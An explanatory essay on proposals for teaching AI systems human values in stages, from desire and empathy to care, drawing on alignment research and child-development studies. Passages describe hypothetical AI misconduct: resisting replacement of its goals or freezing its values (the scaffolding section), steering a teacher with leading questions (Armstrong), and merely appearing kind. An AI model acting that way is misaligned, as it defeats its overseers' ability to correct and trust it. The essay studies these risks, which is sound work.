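# Building an AI's Understanding of Human Values from Simpler Parts such as Desire and Empathy

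## What does it mean to build an understanding of values from simpler parts?

Value learning is the approach to AI safety in which an AI system learns what people value, instead of having programmers write it in. Some researchers propose that the system learn in stages. It would first learn simpler things, such as how to tell agents from objects, work out what those agents want and respond to how they feel. It would then use these to understand what people care about more broadly. A *component* is a simpler capacity, motive or piece of what people value that a system can learn, or a designer can specify, separately from the rest. *Staged construction* means acquiring components in an order where earlier ones help with later ones.

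Researchers try to build an understanding of values from simpler parts because the more direct routes look bad. One is to write human values down as a program. *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), by the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, illustrates the difficulty with a story. A person in a wheelchair, whose mother is inside a burning building, has a device that can bring about any physically possible outcome. The device doesn't take English, so the person scans a photograph of the mother and sets the device to increase her distance from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and throws her body into the sky. With explosions ruled out, she falls from a second-storey window and breaks her neck. The person also cares about her health, her state of mind, her friends and the family dog, so the wish would need a clause for each and a way to weigh them against each other.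 Yudkowsky concludes that "there is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality."

The usual response is to have the machine learn what nobody can program. Petersen (2020), in *Machines learning values*, points out that this has already worked for the board game Go, and thinks it is the best hope for values too. But a learner learns from a finite number of examples, so designers have to hope that the rule it finds stays close to the true one in cases far from those examples, as AISafety.info's *What are inductive biases* explains. De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, calls the resulting difficulty the value generalization problem. For example, he has never had to run away from a scorpion in his bedroom, yet he cares a good deal about not having one there. A music service can guess a listener's taste from the habits of millions of others,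 but no such record exists for a technology nobody has used or a catastrophe that has never happened. The more an AI system can affect, the more of these cases it has to get right.

The hope behind staged construction is that the right early lessons will lead a system to extend its examples roughly as a person would. Turing (1950) proposed an early version, though his goal was to build intelligence, not values. He estimated that programming a machine to pass for a human in conversation would take about sixty people fifty years, and suggested writing a program for a child's mind and then educating it. He hoped that a child's brain was like a new notebook, with "Rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets". Reward and punishment could do only part of the teaching, because a pupil who learns from nothing else receives no more information than the number of rewards and punishments. The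 teacher would therefore use them to train the machine to obey orders in some simple language, then use that language to teach the later lessons.

The University of Washington's *Can machines learn morality* (2025) describes a project in which the child-development researcher Andrew Meltzoff and two computer scientists try to train an AI system to value altruism by having it observe people, as a child does. But in *Human Values Are Contingent*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that nobody can simply raise an AI like a child, because culture shapes people as it does only given the exact makeup of human brains. If they are right, much of the difficulty lies in what the AI contains before it starts learning.

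### Wanting, valuing and feeling with others

A *desire* is a state that moves an agent to bring something about. A *value* is something a person cares about, including things they have never acted on or thought about, such as a bedroom free of scorpions. *Defining Human Values for Value Learners* (Sotala, 2016) borrows an example from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, in which someone with an addiction desires a drug but also desires not to desire it. The craving is a desire, but most people would hesitate to count it among the addict's values. Desires are simpler in this respect, because a person can have one without endorsing it on reflection. De Font-Reaulx doesn't insist on the distinction and lets readers substitute "desire" or "preference" for "value", and Sotala says the field has no satisfactory definition of human values.

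People value some things for their own sake and others for what they lead to. In Petersen's example, someone wants money for a holiday, wants the holiday in order to relax, and wants to relax in order to feel good, but has little to say about why they want to feel good. Feeling good is a *final value*, while the money, the holiday and relaxing are *instrumental values*.

Machine learning has a similar-looking distinction. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error to get more of a numerical signal, called reward. The *reward function* is the rule that produces the signal, and the *learned value estimate* is the system's prediction of how much reward a situation will lead to. (Textbooks call this estimate a "value function", which is easily confused with what people value.) In Sotala's human parallel, the victim of an assault may later feel fear at the mere thought of walking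 down the same street. The street didn't cause the pain, but the victim has learned to expect pain there. Pain here is an *innate drive*, a source of reward or punishment that the learner has before learning begins.

Researchers disagree about whether anything learned in this way can become a final value. Petersen reports the philosopher Nick Bostrom's view that a reinforcement learner never gains new final values and only gets better at estimating what serves its fixed reward function. Sotala takes nearly the opposite view of humans. On his definition, human values are concepts that group together situations in which a person has received rewards, and people come to value those situations for their own sake. The disagreement matters for staged construction because, if Bostrom's description fits machines, a system that starts from a few built-in rewards will only ever acquire new means of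 getting them, even if its later behaviour looks wise.

*Inverse reinforcement learning* means inferring the reward function that would explain an agent's behaviour. If a shopper takes a can of anchovies off the shelf, perhaps he likes anchovies. But he may have wanted tuna and misread the can, as de Font-Reaulx notes, and an onlooker would see the same movement. In a Future of Life Institute article, the AI researcher Owain Evans describes someone who promises to clean the house but can't resist a last-minute invitation to a party. That might be a lapse, or it might show that the person values living for the moment.

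Recognising the shopper's mistake with the anchovies takes *theory of mind*, the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and feelings to others and use these to predict their behaviour. An observer who knows that the shopper hates anchovies can infer that he didn't mean to choose them. *Cognitive empathy* is the part of theory of mind that involves knowing what another person feels, whatever one then does about it. *Affective empathy* is a change in one's own state in response to another's feelings, like wincing when someone drops a rock on their toe. Yudkowsky and Soares guess that our ancestors first modelled other minds to work out who was a friend and who was about to betray them. They suggest that the easiest way to do this was to simulate the other person's situation in their own brains, which made them feel some of that person's pain. An AI doesn't start with a humanlike brain to reuse,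 so on their account it could learn what people feel without sharing the feeling. Affective empathy is also not enough for *caring*, which means being motivated by another's welfare for its own sake, because someone distressed by the sight of an injury may leave the room instead of helping.

### What counts as a part

The word "component" covers three kinds of thing. Safety and companionship are value content, meaning things people care about. Inferring desires is a capacity of the learner, and distress at someone else's distress is a motive of the learner. One kind can exist without the others. A dog that whines when its owner cries may have something like the motive, with little idea of what is wrong. An insurer's database holds a lot of value content, in the form of what people will pay to protect, but has no concern for whether they lose it.

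Proposals often shift between these senses. Kuhn, Pang and Chauhan (2026), in *Artificial Empathy*, describe a system that watches an environment and works out which parts of it are agents and what policy, or rule of action, an agent follows. In their experiment, one agent in a small grid world headed for an edge while a decoy wandered at random, and the system learned to imitate the purposeful one. They call this task "purely epistemic", so they have demonstrated a capacity. Yet they name it empathy and write that a system which went on to merge its own policy with the policies of agents around it would have "the propensity to care for other agents". Any caring would have to come from that merging, which they leave to future work. An accurate model of someone's goal doesn't determine how much weight to give that goal, and a competitor would want the same model in order to obstruct it.

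Petersen, who proposes that many simple values could blend into one complex value, makes a milder version of the same shift. His example is an academic who weighs research, comfort and culture when choosing between two universities, and these are pieces of value content. But he explains in a footnote that by simple values in humans he ultimately means biological reinforcers to do with food, fighting, fleeing and reproduction, which are closer to motives. The fact that people weigh research against comfort doesn't show that a machine with several reward signals would blend them into anything a person would recognise as a value.

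A result about a component such as empathy supports the proposal only to the extent that researchers tested the sense of the word that the proposal needs. If a model correctly predicts strangers' wishes, that is evidence of a capacity, but it doesn't show whether those wishes affect what the model does. Simulated agents that help each other because their designers rewarded them for others' relief have the motive, but they might still be very bad at working out what would relieve a person.

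### Knowing and caring

A skilled con artist can understand a person well without caring about his welfare. Suppose she targets a lonely widower. She notices that he misses conversation more than romance, that he is proud of his judgement of character, and that he would never forgive himself for turning away someone in trouble. She is right about all of this, and she uses it to empty his savings account. Her theory of mind and cognitive empathy are excellent, but his welfare isn't among her motives, so the better she understands him, the more harm she can do. She would also pass any test of whether she knows what he wants or what a kind person would do for him.

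In May 2024, Yudkowsky added a preface to his burning-building story to insist on this distinction. He wrote that he had never meant that a superintelligence would fail to understand human values, and that their complexity matters for what designers would have to get it to want. Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, accepts the distinction but separates both understanding and caring from specifying values. Specifying values means having a function that people can openly consult to learn how good an outcome is. Barnett argued that GPT-4, a leading language model at the time, was on the way to supplying one, because people could ask it ethical questions and usually get sensible answers. He thought Yudkowsky's colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had expected this to be harder than it was. He did not argue that GPT-4 cared about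 human values. As a human example of understanding without caring, he quotes a research agenda from the institute, which says that people who learn that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction do not start to find contraceptives abhorrent.

Understanding may still help with caring. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be*, grants that a system can know what honesty means without having any motive to be honest. But he notes that language models have to grasp such concepts very early, because their training begins with a vast amount of human writing, and he gives this as a reason to doubt the core argument of Yudkowsky and Soares's book. This offers some hope for building in stages, since a motive has to be directed at something, and a learner that already has a concept of another's welfare gives later training something to aim at. But that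 training might equally produce a motive to look kind. Turing remarked that the teacher of a learning machine would often be largely ignorant of what was going on inside it, even when able to some extent to predict its behaviour. Such a teacher could have trouble telling whether the machine cares about others or only appears to.

### Why the parts may not add up

The main reason to doubt that a few parts could be enough is the complexity-of-value thesis, the subject of Yudkowsky's *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI* (2011). In *Complexity of value*, Yudkowsky argues that if an AI takes in no further information from humans once its designers have finished it, no short specification of what it should want would lead it to do acceptably right things. He starts from the philosopher William Frankena's list of things that people seem to value for their own sake, among them life, knowledge,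 beauty, friendship, freedom and novelty. Attempts to reduce one item to another tend to fail when the optimizer is powerful. Freedom often makes people happier, so a weak maximizer of happiness might promote it, but a strong one would drop freedom and produce a large number of brains set to maximum happiness. In his view, factual reasoning has a compact core (prefer simple hypotheses that fit the evidence), which is how a species that evolved to find fruit could go on to explain the motion of the planets. Values have no such core, so good conduct on familiar problems is weak evidence of good conduct on an unfamiliar one. To illustrate that values are also fragile, he imagined in *Value is Fragile* (2009) a mind with almost everything that humans value except boredom, which replays one highly optimized experience until the end of time.

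If this is right, growing values from a smaller start is appealing because nobody could write out the full list. The worry is that a handful of components won't generate the rest. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, another supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares warn that giving a superintelligence some humanlike values is different from giving it all of them at a low weight. It might still act on low-weight values once it had satisfied the others, but it would never act on values it lacked.

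Part of Yudkowsky's argument that human values have no simple core is that most long strings of data have no short description, so any given attempt to compress human values will probably fail. This seems weak on its own, because human values are not a random string, and Yudkowsky himself allows that a fairly simple program might in principle pick out something like them by re-running evolutionary histories, though doing so would be unacceptable. De Font-Reaulx goes further and calls the claim of irreducible complexity false. He is confident that Emmanuel Macron's cousin, whom he has never met, would not want a scorpion in the bedroom, because it would threaten things the cousin surely values, such as health. This is a good account of instrumental values, and it suggests that a machine has less to learn separately than the number and variety of human concerns would imply. But it does not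 shorten Frankena's list of things people value for their own sake.

The thesis is most directly an argument against specifying human values as a short list. It is a much weaker argument against a simple capacity for learning values, because Yudkowsky restricts it to systems that no longer consult humans. Caring about another person is harder to classify. It can be described briefly and takes its detail from the other person, so a simple mechanism might produce complex values. But someone still has to specify what counts as that person's welfare. Yudkowsky imagines an AI trying to work out what its programmers mean by worthwhile happiness. It suggests a universe full of tiny learning programs that receive high rewards, then a human brain with a wire in its pleasure centre, then a human in a simulated world. Each time, the programmers have to supply a fact that their earlier answers did not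 contain.

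## Which parts have been proposed, and in what order?

Proposals for building up values differ most over what a system must contain before it starts learning. Some start with emotional drives like a mammal's, and others with little more than a motive to help. They also differ on whether the system should understand people before it cares about them.

### Growing values or swapping them in

The philosopher Nick Bostrom described two early options in *Superintelligence* (2014), both meant to deal with a problem of timing. A young AI can't yet represent concepts like friendship or fairness, so its designers can't give it those as goals. But if they wait until it is far more capable than they are, it may be able to stop them from changing the goals it has. *Superintelligence 20*, a reading-group guide to this part of the book, explains that the AI presumably has to interact with the world to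 learn these concepts, so leaving it switched off in the meantime wouldn't help.

Bostrom's first option, *associative value accretion*, imitates how people acquire values. People start with some simple preferences and with mechanisms that produce new values as they go through life, such as caring about a particular football club or grandchild. A designer could try to build similar mechanisms into an AI. Human upbringing shows that this can work in a human brain, but it is much weaker evidence that a designer could specify the mechanisms, since nobody knows in detail what the human ones consist of.

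The AI might also switch off the machinery that changes its values. People rarely try to switch theirs off, even though it changes what they care about. Bostrom explains this partly by saying that humans are not well described as utility maximizers, agents that always pick whatever scores highest on one fixed measure. A participant in the reading group added that people can't easily edit themselves and badly underestimate how far their values will shift. An AI that its designers understand well enough to build might have neither limitation, so it could freeze its values early, while they were still crude.

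In the second option, *motivational scaffolding*, designers give the AI simple temporary goals that they can write in code. The AI learns about the world while pursuing these goals, and once its concepts are good enough, the designers replace the goals with the ones they wanted all along. An idea from the computer scientist Ernest Davis, in a review that the reading guide quotes, could serve as the replacement. Designers would choose a group of admirable dead people and tell the AI not to do anything that most of them would have seriously disapproved of. The people have to be dead so that the AI can't manipulate them. Davis admits that this is impossible until an AI understands a great deal, and the temporary goals are meant to help it reach that understanding.

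Scaffolding requires someone to replace the AI's temporary goals later. In a passage quoted in Productivity Readers' *Superintelligence* (2020), Bostrom warns that these are final goals for the AI, so it "might be expected to resist having them replaced". For example, an AI that wants only to answer physics questions can predict that it will answer fewer of them once its goals are replaced. Davis finds it hard to see why it would be difficult to make an AI follow human morality if it understood it. One possible reason, under scaffolding, is that the AI already wants something else by the time it understands morality.

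Learning values gradually has a related weakness. In *Motivated Value Selection*, Armstrong (2015) studies agents that have a motive to influence which values they end up with. An agent that learns its values from a teacher's answers, but already cares how things turn out, may ask leading questions to steer the teacher towards values that are easy to satisfy. Armstrong works out when this problem arises and describes an "indifferent" agent that avoids it, but a designer would have to build in the indifference from the start.

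### Starting from mammalian emotions

Bostrom's options leave open what the starting preferences should be. *Mammalian Value Systems* (Sarma and Hay, 2016) is more specific. It informally divides human values into mammalian values (emotional systems that humans share with other mammals), human cognition, and several thousand years of social and cultural evolution. These mammalian values are closer to innate drives than to things a person cares about, and they resemble the biological reinforcers that Petersen hopes to blend into complex values.

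They take their list from the neuroscientists Jaak Panksepp and Lucy Biven, who describe seven systems:

- *Seeking* drives exploration and supports the other systems, as when a mother goes looking for food for her young.
- *Rage* directs an animal at a specific threat.
- *Fear* tends to begin with freezing and may turn into flight.
- *Lust* governs courtship and reproduction.
- *Care* is tenderness towards offspring and other loved ones.
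- *Panic/grief* is the pain of separation, which pushes a young animal back towards company.
- *Play* builds friendships and skills, often with the animals taking turns at being dominant.

Panksepp and Biven locate the circuits for these emotions mostly in regions deep beneath the cortex, which is highly developed in humans. In Sarma and Hay's proposal, an AI would begin with the mammalian systems and then study human behaviour, literature and film. It would gradually add the finer points of human society to its picture of human values, without having to relive human history.

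The practical benefit would be faster learning. An AI that infers people's goals from their behaviour has to start with a guess about what those goals might be. With a better guess, it needs fewer examples and makes fewer harmful mistakes while learning. Sarma and Hay imagine a household robot that works out that the family pet is nutritious but doesn't recognise what the animal means to the family. A robot that expected humans to form attachments would have a better chance of understanding why the family strokes the pet and pays its vet's bills.

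Sarma and Hay leave unclear whether the seven systems are meant to be the AI's guess about people or its own motives. They present the systems as a first approximation to what the AI is trying to learn, but they also describe desirable behaviour as "mammalian values merged with AI cognition". The difference matters a lot for rage and fear. A good guess about people should include both, because people have both. But few people would want to install them in a machine, and Sarma and Hay quote the computer scientist Stuart Russell's principle that an AI should have no innate desire to protect itself. The proposal is more convincing as a guess about people, but then it only provides knowledge of what people feel, and the AI's concern for them has to come from somewhere else.

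Sarma and Hay also hope that shared emotions will make human conflicts easier to resolve. In their example, one friend wants Indian food and the other wants Italian. Once they learn that one likes spice and the other likes noodles, they choose Thai. The example is convenient, since shared emotions can also cause conflict. Two parents fight over custody of a child because they both have the same care system.

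The science behind the seven systems is also in dispute. In a follow-up paper, *AI Safety and Reproducibility*, Sarma, Hay and Safron (2017) call the three-part division "simply one possible framing" and ask researchers to replicate the key findings before anyone designs an AI around them. They mention the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett, who suggests that the existing work on emotion may rest on questionable interpretations of unreliable studies. Barrett belongs to a camp that thinks people mostly construct emotions through social inference. If that is right, much of what Sarma and Hay start with depends on culture, which comes last in their sequence.

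A more recent proposal also draws on human evolution, but at a later stage. It defines human values as evolutionary adaptations concerning which outcomes humans prefer. The definition covers only what people share through evolution, not everything a person cares about. Some of these adaptations serve the individual, such as wanting all the money in every bank in town. Others are compromises that let people live together, such as accepting that nearly all of that money belongs to someone else. The proposal offers a definition and a field of research to start from, though its author concedes that much of the field consists of plausible but untested stories. Evolved intuitions also rank only some outcomes. People have a strong intuition against killing everyone, but their intuitions give little guidance on how to trade individual freedom against social cohesion.

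The evolutionary proposal assumes that designers already have an AI close enough to alignment that it wants to learn the rest. That AI would use evolutionary psychology to work out what to aim for. Critics object that evolution also gave people ambition, a taste for dominance and a tendency to favour their own group. The author answers that the AI should serve human values without having human drives itself, much as a beaver's dam serves the beaver. This deals with the danger of an ambitious AI, but an AI that faithfully served people's group loyalties could still do a lot of harm. The author responds that reflection leads people in a world of nuclear weapons to treat the whole species as their group. Where people's evolved tastes hurt them, as with sugar and fat, the AI should ask what they would want if they knew more. The proposal therefore also needs a second process, which evolutionary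 psychology doesn't settle, to decide which of their evolved drives and tastes people endorse.

### Starting from what people find rewarding

Sotala would have the AI begin one step earlier, with the experiences that lead a person to value things. He criticizes the economist's idea of a preference, which maps the state of a person and the world to a choice. Economists like this idea because it lets them predict what people will buy without knowing why, but it treats preferences as having no parts that a machine could learn separately.

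In one of his examples, psychologists showed young children a tray with five treats and a tray with two, and told them they would get the treats on the tray they *didn't* point at. Three-year-olds often pointed at the tray with five, even though they understood the rule. A machine that inferred preferences from their choices would conclude that they wanted fewer treats.

He also shows that preferences alone are a poor guide to new situations. American law traditionally gave landowners everything above their land, to an indefinite height. After the aeroplane was invented, Congress made the airways public, and the Supreme Court upheld the decision in 1946 because otherwise every transcontinental flight would have involved a long series of trespasses. A machine that knew only that people preferred ownership to extend upwards forever could not have predicted this. It would also have needed to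 know why people cared about owning land, and that they would lose little by letting planes pass overhead.

Sotala describes values as concepts that people form from past rewards. These rewards include food, relief from pain, pleasant emotions and perhaps meeting a need for autonomy. Good or bad feelings become attached to the concepts. Culture shapes the process throughout. For example, someone who grows up in a place where temples have zones of increasing purity may later find ideas of sacredness natural and obvious.

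Some evidence supports the step from rewards to concepts. DeepMind researchers trained an AI system to play Atari games and examined how it represented different moments in Space Invaders. It represented scenes similarly when it predicted similar rewards from them, even when they looked quite different on screen. This shows that learning from reward can shape how a system groups situations, but not that the system valued any of those situations for their own sake, which is the part of Sotala's theory that would matter most for a machine.

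The best experimental support here for staged construction comes from simulations by Satinder Singh and colleagues, which Sotala describes. Their agents spent the first half of their lives unable to do anything that improved their evolutionary fitness. The researchers searched for the reward function that led to the highest fitness over a lifetime. The best one rewarded agents for practising simple behaviours in "childhood" that they would need as adults, and these agents did better than ones that had to learn the whole chain from scratch. So building in a reward for an early stage can improve later performance. But the agents learned skills early on, and the researchers could measure fitness exactly, whereas nobody has a comparable score for how well a machine has understood human values.

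Under Sotala's plan, a value-learning AI would first work out what a particular person finds rewarding. It would then map the person's concepts and the feelings attached to them, and use the map to rank possible outcomes. When unsure about an outcome, it could estimate how rewarding the person would find living in it, and so how they would come to value it. One danger is that the AI would rewire the person's brain to find everything rewarding. To prevent this, Sotala would have the AI evaluate its own actions in the same way, so that it would not rewire anyone whose present values reject the idea.

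All these parts belong to the human, and the AI only studies them. Sotala takes for granted that the AI will want to act on its map of human values. He acknowledges other gaps, including that his framework is too vague to make new predictions. It also doesn't fully explain why people act against their higher-order desires, which is awkward because he uses such a person, the addict who wishes not to want the drug, as an objection to defining values as preferences.

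### Starting from a motive to help

The AI researcher Jake Cannell's essay *LOVE in a simbox is all you need* proposes that designers who can't list what people value might still build an AI that wants to promote it. LOVE stands for "Learning Other's Values or Empowerment", as Bayesian Investor's *Blog post review* (2022) explains, and a simbox is a simulated world where designers can watch AI systems grow up. *Empowerment* means a person's long-term ability to achieve whatever goals they are likely to have. For example, a teenager who hasn't chosen a career is better off with good health, an education and some savings, whichever career she picks, so someone could help her a lot without knowing what she will eventually want.

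Cannell's acronym covers two goals, empowering people and learning their values, and he doesn't commit to either one. Empowerment is simpler to specify, so designers are less likely to get it wrong. But an AI devoted to it might keep a person alive and rich while paying too little attention to their pain. Learning the person's actual values through empathy would avoid this if it worked, but it is harder to get right. Cannell suspects that in humans, inherited social instincts give a rough early signal of how others are doing, that people use this signal to learn proper empathy, and that this empathy eventually widens into something like concern for others' empowerment. As evidence, he points to people who work for the welfare of animals very unlike themselves.

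One critic of the proposal argued that designers can't train an AI to model humans first and make it care about them later, because there are many accurate ways to model a human. An AI could treat a person as a mechanism for keeping oxygen and vitamins in balance, as a buyer whose values are whatever they spend money on, or as a single agent together with their clothes and phone. It might settle on a model that predicts people well but leaves out what they mean by their values. Cannell replied that he has a brain-like AI in mind, and that brains don't model each other in any of these ways. The critic ended up less worried about empowerment, but still thought that an AI raised in a very different environment could miss whole dimensions of what people value. If so, that would also be a problem for motivational scaffolding, which relies on an AI forming the right concepts while it still wants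 something else.

Hewson (2024), in *Combining Theory of Mind and Kindness for Self-Supervised Human-AI Alignment*, sets out the most detailed order. The system first learns to move and to predict what it will sense. In the second stage it builds models of its own movements and its surroundings. In the third it starts to see other agents' actions as goal-directed and works out what is visible from their position. In the fourth it imitates others and simulates their thinking. It doesn't share others' emotions or grasp that they have their own beliefs and desires until the fifth. Each stage pairs two abilities that Hewson expects to improve each other. He draws on neuroscience, for instance findings that one brain region, the temporoparietal junction, is involved both in seeing a scene from another position and in working out what someone thinks. This overlap makes it plausible that the two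 abilities are related, but it doesn't establish that a machine has to learn them in this order.

After the five stages, Hewson adds the motive. He defines kindness as the drive to maximise the rewards of everyone the system knows about. In slightly simplified notation, the system chooses its actions to maximise

Σⱼ E[ Σₖ γᵏ Rⱼ(k) ]

where Rⱼ(k) is the reward that person *j* receives *k* steps from now, and E is the expected value. The factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes distant rewards count for less. The outer sum runs over all known individuals and gives them equal weight, so a large enough benefit to one person can outweigh losses to several others.

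The system can't observe anyone's reward function, so Hewson assumes that people's rewards and behaviour resemble its own. In a conversation, the system would write a reply and then swap the name labels, which puts it in the other person's position. It would predict how that person responds and train on the reward it expects them to get. Hewson says in *We Urgently Need Intrinsically Kind Machines* (2024), which presents a simpler version, that the assumption "will be far from the truth". For example, a system that found novelty rewarding might try to comfort a grieving man with surprising facts. The simpler version also considers only the person in the conversation, so the system could be kind to a user by helping them hurt someone else.

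The objective in the longer paper covers everyone the system knows about, but Hewson defers the question of how to infer what each person finds rewarding. This leaves the fifth stage at odds with the objective, since by then the system is supposed to have learned that other people want different things. Maximising reward also raises the problem of the addict again. Hewson chose reward because people's reward functions already include motives for autonomy and freedom, but they presumably include cravings as well.

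Hewson's order is also less strict for language models. Ordinary training on text covers parts of the first four stages at once, and he recommends alternating it with training on rewards, so his stages are closer to a list of abilities than a sequence.

### Public calls for built-in care

In 2025 three of the best-known researchers in AI publicly backed much simpler versions of the idea. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, told the Ai4 conference in Las Vegas in August that AI systems should have something like maternal instincts. He argued that a baby and its mother are the only case he knows of in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one. He admitted he didn't know how to give AI systems such instincts technically.

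Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, replied on LinkedIn that this was a simplified version of what he had been recommending for years. He wants AI systems that can act only to complete objectives people give them, within built-in guardrails. The main guardrails are submission to humans and empathy, which can conflict. A good mother, for example, empathizes with her baby but doesn't submit when it wants to play with a knife. LeCun didn't explain in his brief post which guardrail should take priority then.

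In November Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who now runs Safe Superintelligence, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that it may be easier to build an AI that cares about all sentient life than one that cares only about humans. He expects the AI to be sentient too, and he thinks people empathise with animals because they model others with the same brain circuits they use to model themselves. Patel objected that most sentient beings might eventually be AIs, making humans a tiny minority of those the system cared about. Sutskever accepted that sentience might not be the best criterion.

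These were brief public remarks, and none included a design. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who draws on neuroscience, has gone further towards a design by trying to work out what the brain's innate social drives are.

### How the proposals compare

Nobody has built any of these proposals as a complete system. Hewson comes closest, with an architecture and pseudocode, but he has run no experiments. Researchers have built some of the parts. Singh and colleagues' agents learned better with rewards for early practice, and Tim Franzmeyer and colleagues have trained small simulated agents to increase the number of states another agent can reach, a goal close to Cannell's empowerment.

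| Proposal | Built in | Learned | Order | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Associative value accretion | Simple preferences and machinery for acquiring values | Most values | Machinery, then experience | Sketch |
| Motivational scaffolding | Simple temporary goals | Concepts | Temporary goals, concepts, replacement goals | Sketch |
| Mammalian values | Seven emotional systems | Details of human society | Emotions, then observation | Sketch |
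| Evolutionary psychology | A definition of human values and a wish to learn them | What humans evolved to prefer | Near-alignment, then research | Sketch |
| Values from rewards | Left open | A person's rewards, concepts and feelings | Rewards, concepts, ranking of outcomes | Sketch, with experiments on related ideas |
| Empowerment and empathy | Social instincts in a brain-like AI | Other people's goals | Instincts, empathy, wider concern | Sketch, with a related aim tested in small simulations |
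| Five stages and kindness | Reward signals and the kindness objective | Movement, perspective-taking, theory of mind | Five stages, then kindness | Architecture and pseudocode, no experiments |
| The 2025 public calls | Maternal instincts, guardrails or care for sentient life | Left open | Care from the start | Suggestions only |

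## Do children acquire values in this order?

Children are the only learners who have ever acquired human values, so they are the obvious place to check an order like Hewson's five stages. Developmental psychologists know a good deal about when the abilities in such stages appear, but much less about whether an earlier ability helps produce a later one.

### Desires before beliefs

Repacholi and Gopnik, in *Early Reasoning About Desires* (1997), used crackers and broccoli to find out when children realise that other people's tastes can differ from their own. They tested 81 children aged about 14 months and 78 about 18 months. Each child tried both foods, and 93% preferred the crackers. An experimenter then tasted both. For half of the children, she acted delighted with the broccoli and disgusted by the crackers, and for the other half she did the reverse. She then held out her hand midway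 between the two bowls and asked, "Can you give me some?"

Among the children who gave her anything, 73% of the 18-month-olds chose the food she had liked. Only 54% of the 14-month-olds did, about what guessing would produce. The gap was wider when she had the less usual preference, for broccoli over crackers. Then 69% of the older children gave her broccoli, while 87% of the younger ones gave her crackers. During their second year, children seem to stop assuming that everyone wants what they want.

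The evidence comes from fewer children than the percentages suggest, because 68% of the 14-month-olds and 30% of the 18-month-olds gave the experimenter nothing. Only eight of the younger children responded when she preferred broccoli, so the 87% represents seven children. The children who gave nothing may have understood her and wanted to keep the food. Six of the 18-month-olds held out some food and then took it back, and they did this only with crackers that the experimenter also wanted. Repacholi and Gopnik suggest that these children knew what she wanted and were reluctant to share it. If so, children can know what someone wants and still be unwilling to give it, even at about the earliest age when researchers can detect this knowledge.

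A child could also pass the broccoli test without understanding that desires are personal. In *Children understand subjective (undesirable) desires before they understand subjective (false) beliefs*, Schünemann, Schidelko and colleagues (2022) point out that the child might think broccoli is good for adults and crackers are good for children, much as rotten meat is good for hyenas. To rule this out, they asked 61 German children aged 31 to 58 months about desires that nobody should have. A puppet called Tom says that Monkey should tear up Frog's painting. Monkey puts the painting on a shelf instead, and an experimenter asks the child what Tom wanted Monkey to do.

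In the younger half of the group, 21 of 31 children passed this test. Only 6 of the 31 passed a standard test of *false belief*, in which children predict where a boy will look for a ball that someone moved while he was away. The older children did about equally well on both. This is good evidence that children understand desires, even nasty ones, before they understand false beliefs. But once the researchers allowed for age, a child's performance on desires did not reliably predict the same child's performance on beliefs. This counts slightly against the idea that the earlier ability produces the later one, although a sample of 61 could easily miss a weak connection.

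In 2004 the psychologists Henry Wellman and David Liu turned findings like these into a scale. They gave 75 children, aged roughly three to six, tasks that tested whether they understood five things:

- Two people can want different things (95% passed).
- Two people can believe different things (84%).
- Someone can be ignorant of a fact that the child knows (73%).
- Someone can believe something false (59%).
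- Someone can feel one emotion and show another (32%).

Most of the children fitted the sequence exactly, passing every task up to some point and failing every task after it.

Later researchers found that part of the order depends on where a child grows up. *Scaling of Theory-of-Mind Understandings in Chinese Children* (2006) compares 140 children in Beijing with 135 English-speaking children in the United States and Australia. The sequences were largely the same, but the Beijing children tended to understand ignorance before they understood differences of opinion. Shahaeian, Peterson and colleagues (2011), in *Culture and the sequence of steps in theory of mind development*, found the same order in 58 Iranian children, whom they compared with 77 Australians. The Iranian children were no slower overall. Shahaeian and colleagues connect the difference to a culture that stresses respect for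 elders, avoiding disputes and acquiring knowledge.

The evidence that desire comes early looks stronger. Two- and three-year-olds often talk about what people want and seldom about what they think. *Measurement of Cognition for the National Children's Study* reports this pattern in American, Chinese and Spanish-speaking children, and in deaf children who use sign language. So a designer who wants to copy how children develop has some reason to teach an AI about desires before beliefs, but little reason to follow a particular order in the middle of the scale.

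### Helping, and liking those who help

All of these tasks measure a capacity. *Altruistic Helping in Human Infants and Young Chimpanzees* (Warneken and Tomasello, 2006) tested whether toddlers also have a motive to act on it. The study gave 24 infants aged 18 months ten chances to help a man with problems such as dropping a marker out of reach or bumping into closed cabinet doors while trying to put magazines away. Each infant saw five of the ten tasks as real problems and the other five as control scenes, in which, for example, the man threw the marker on the floor on purpose. Nobody rewarded or praised the infants for helping.

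In six of the ten tasks, infants did the helpful thing significantly more often when the man had a problem than when he didn't, and 22 of the 24 infants helped at least once. They took 5.2 seconds on average to help. In 84% of cases they helped within the first ten seconds, before he had looked at them or said anything about what was wrong.

Helping once in five chances is a lenient standard, but the control scenes make it hard to explain the result as a fondness for picking things up. Warneken and Tomasello conclude that the infants both understood the man's goal and had an altruistic motive. Their case for the understanding is stronger than their case for the motive, because a toddler might enjoy joining in with an adult, or like to see an interrupted action completed, without being concerned for the man's welfare, which caring requires.

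Warneken and Tomasello also tested three young human-raised chimpanzees. All three fetched things that a familiar caretaker was reaching for, but they didn't reliably help with other kinds of problem. The researchers think the chimpanzees were just as willing to help but worse at working out what was needed. If so, a willingness to help can also exist without an understanding of what help is needed.

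Upbringing already affects helping by this age, but even among humans the same lesson doesn't have the same effect everywhere. In *Maternal Socialisation and Infant Helping in Uganda and the UK*, Buryn-Weitzel, Marshall and colleagues followed 43 infants in and around York and 39 in the rural Masindi district of Uganda. At 18 months the Ugandan infants were more likely to help an adult, and often quicker. British mothers used a wider range of methods to encourage helping, while Ugandan mothers were more likely to just expect it. British infants helped more if their mothers used more of these methods. In the Ugandan group the methods made no detectable difference, but infants helped more if their mothers had put more weight on goals such as obedience and harmony when the infants were 11 months old.

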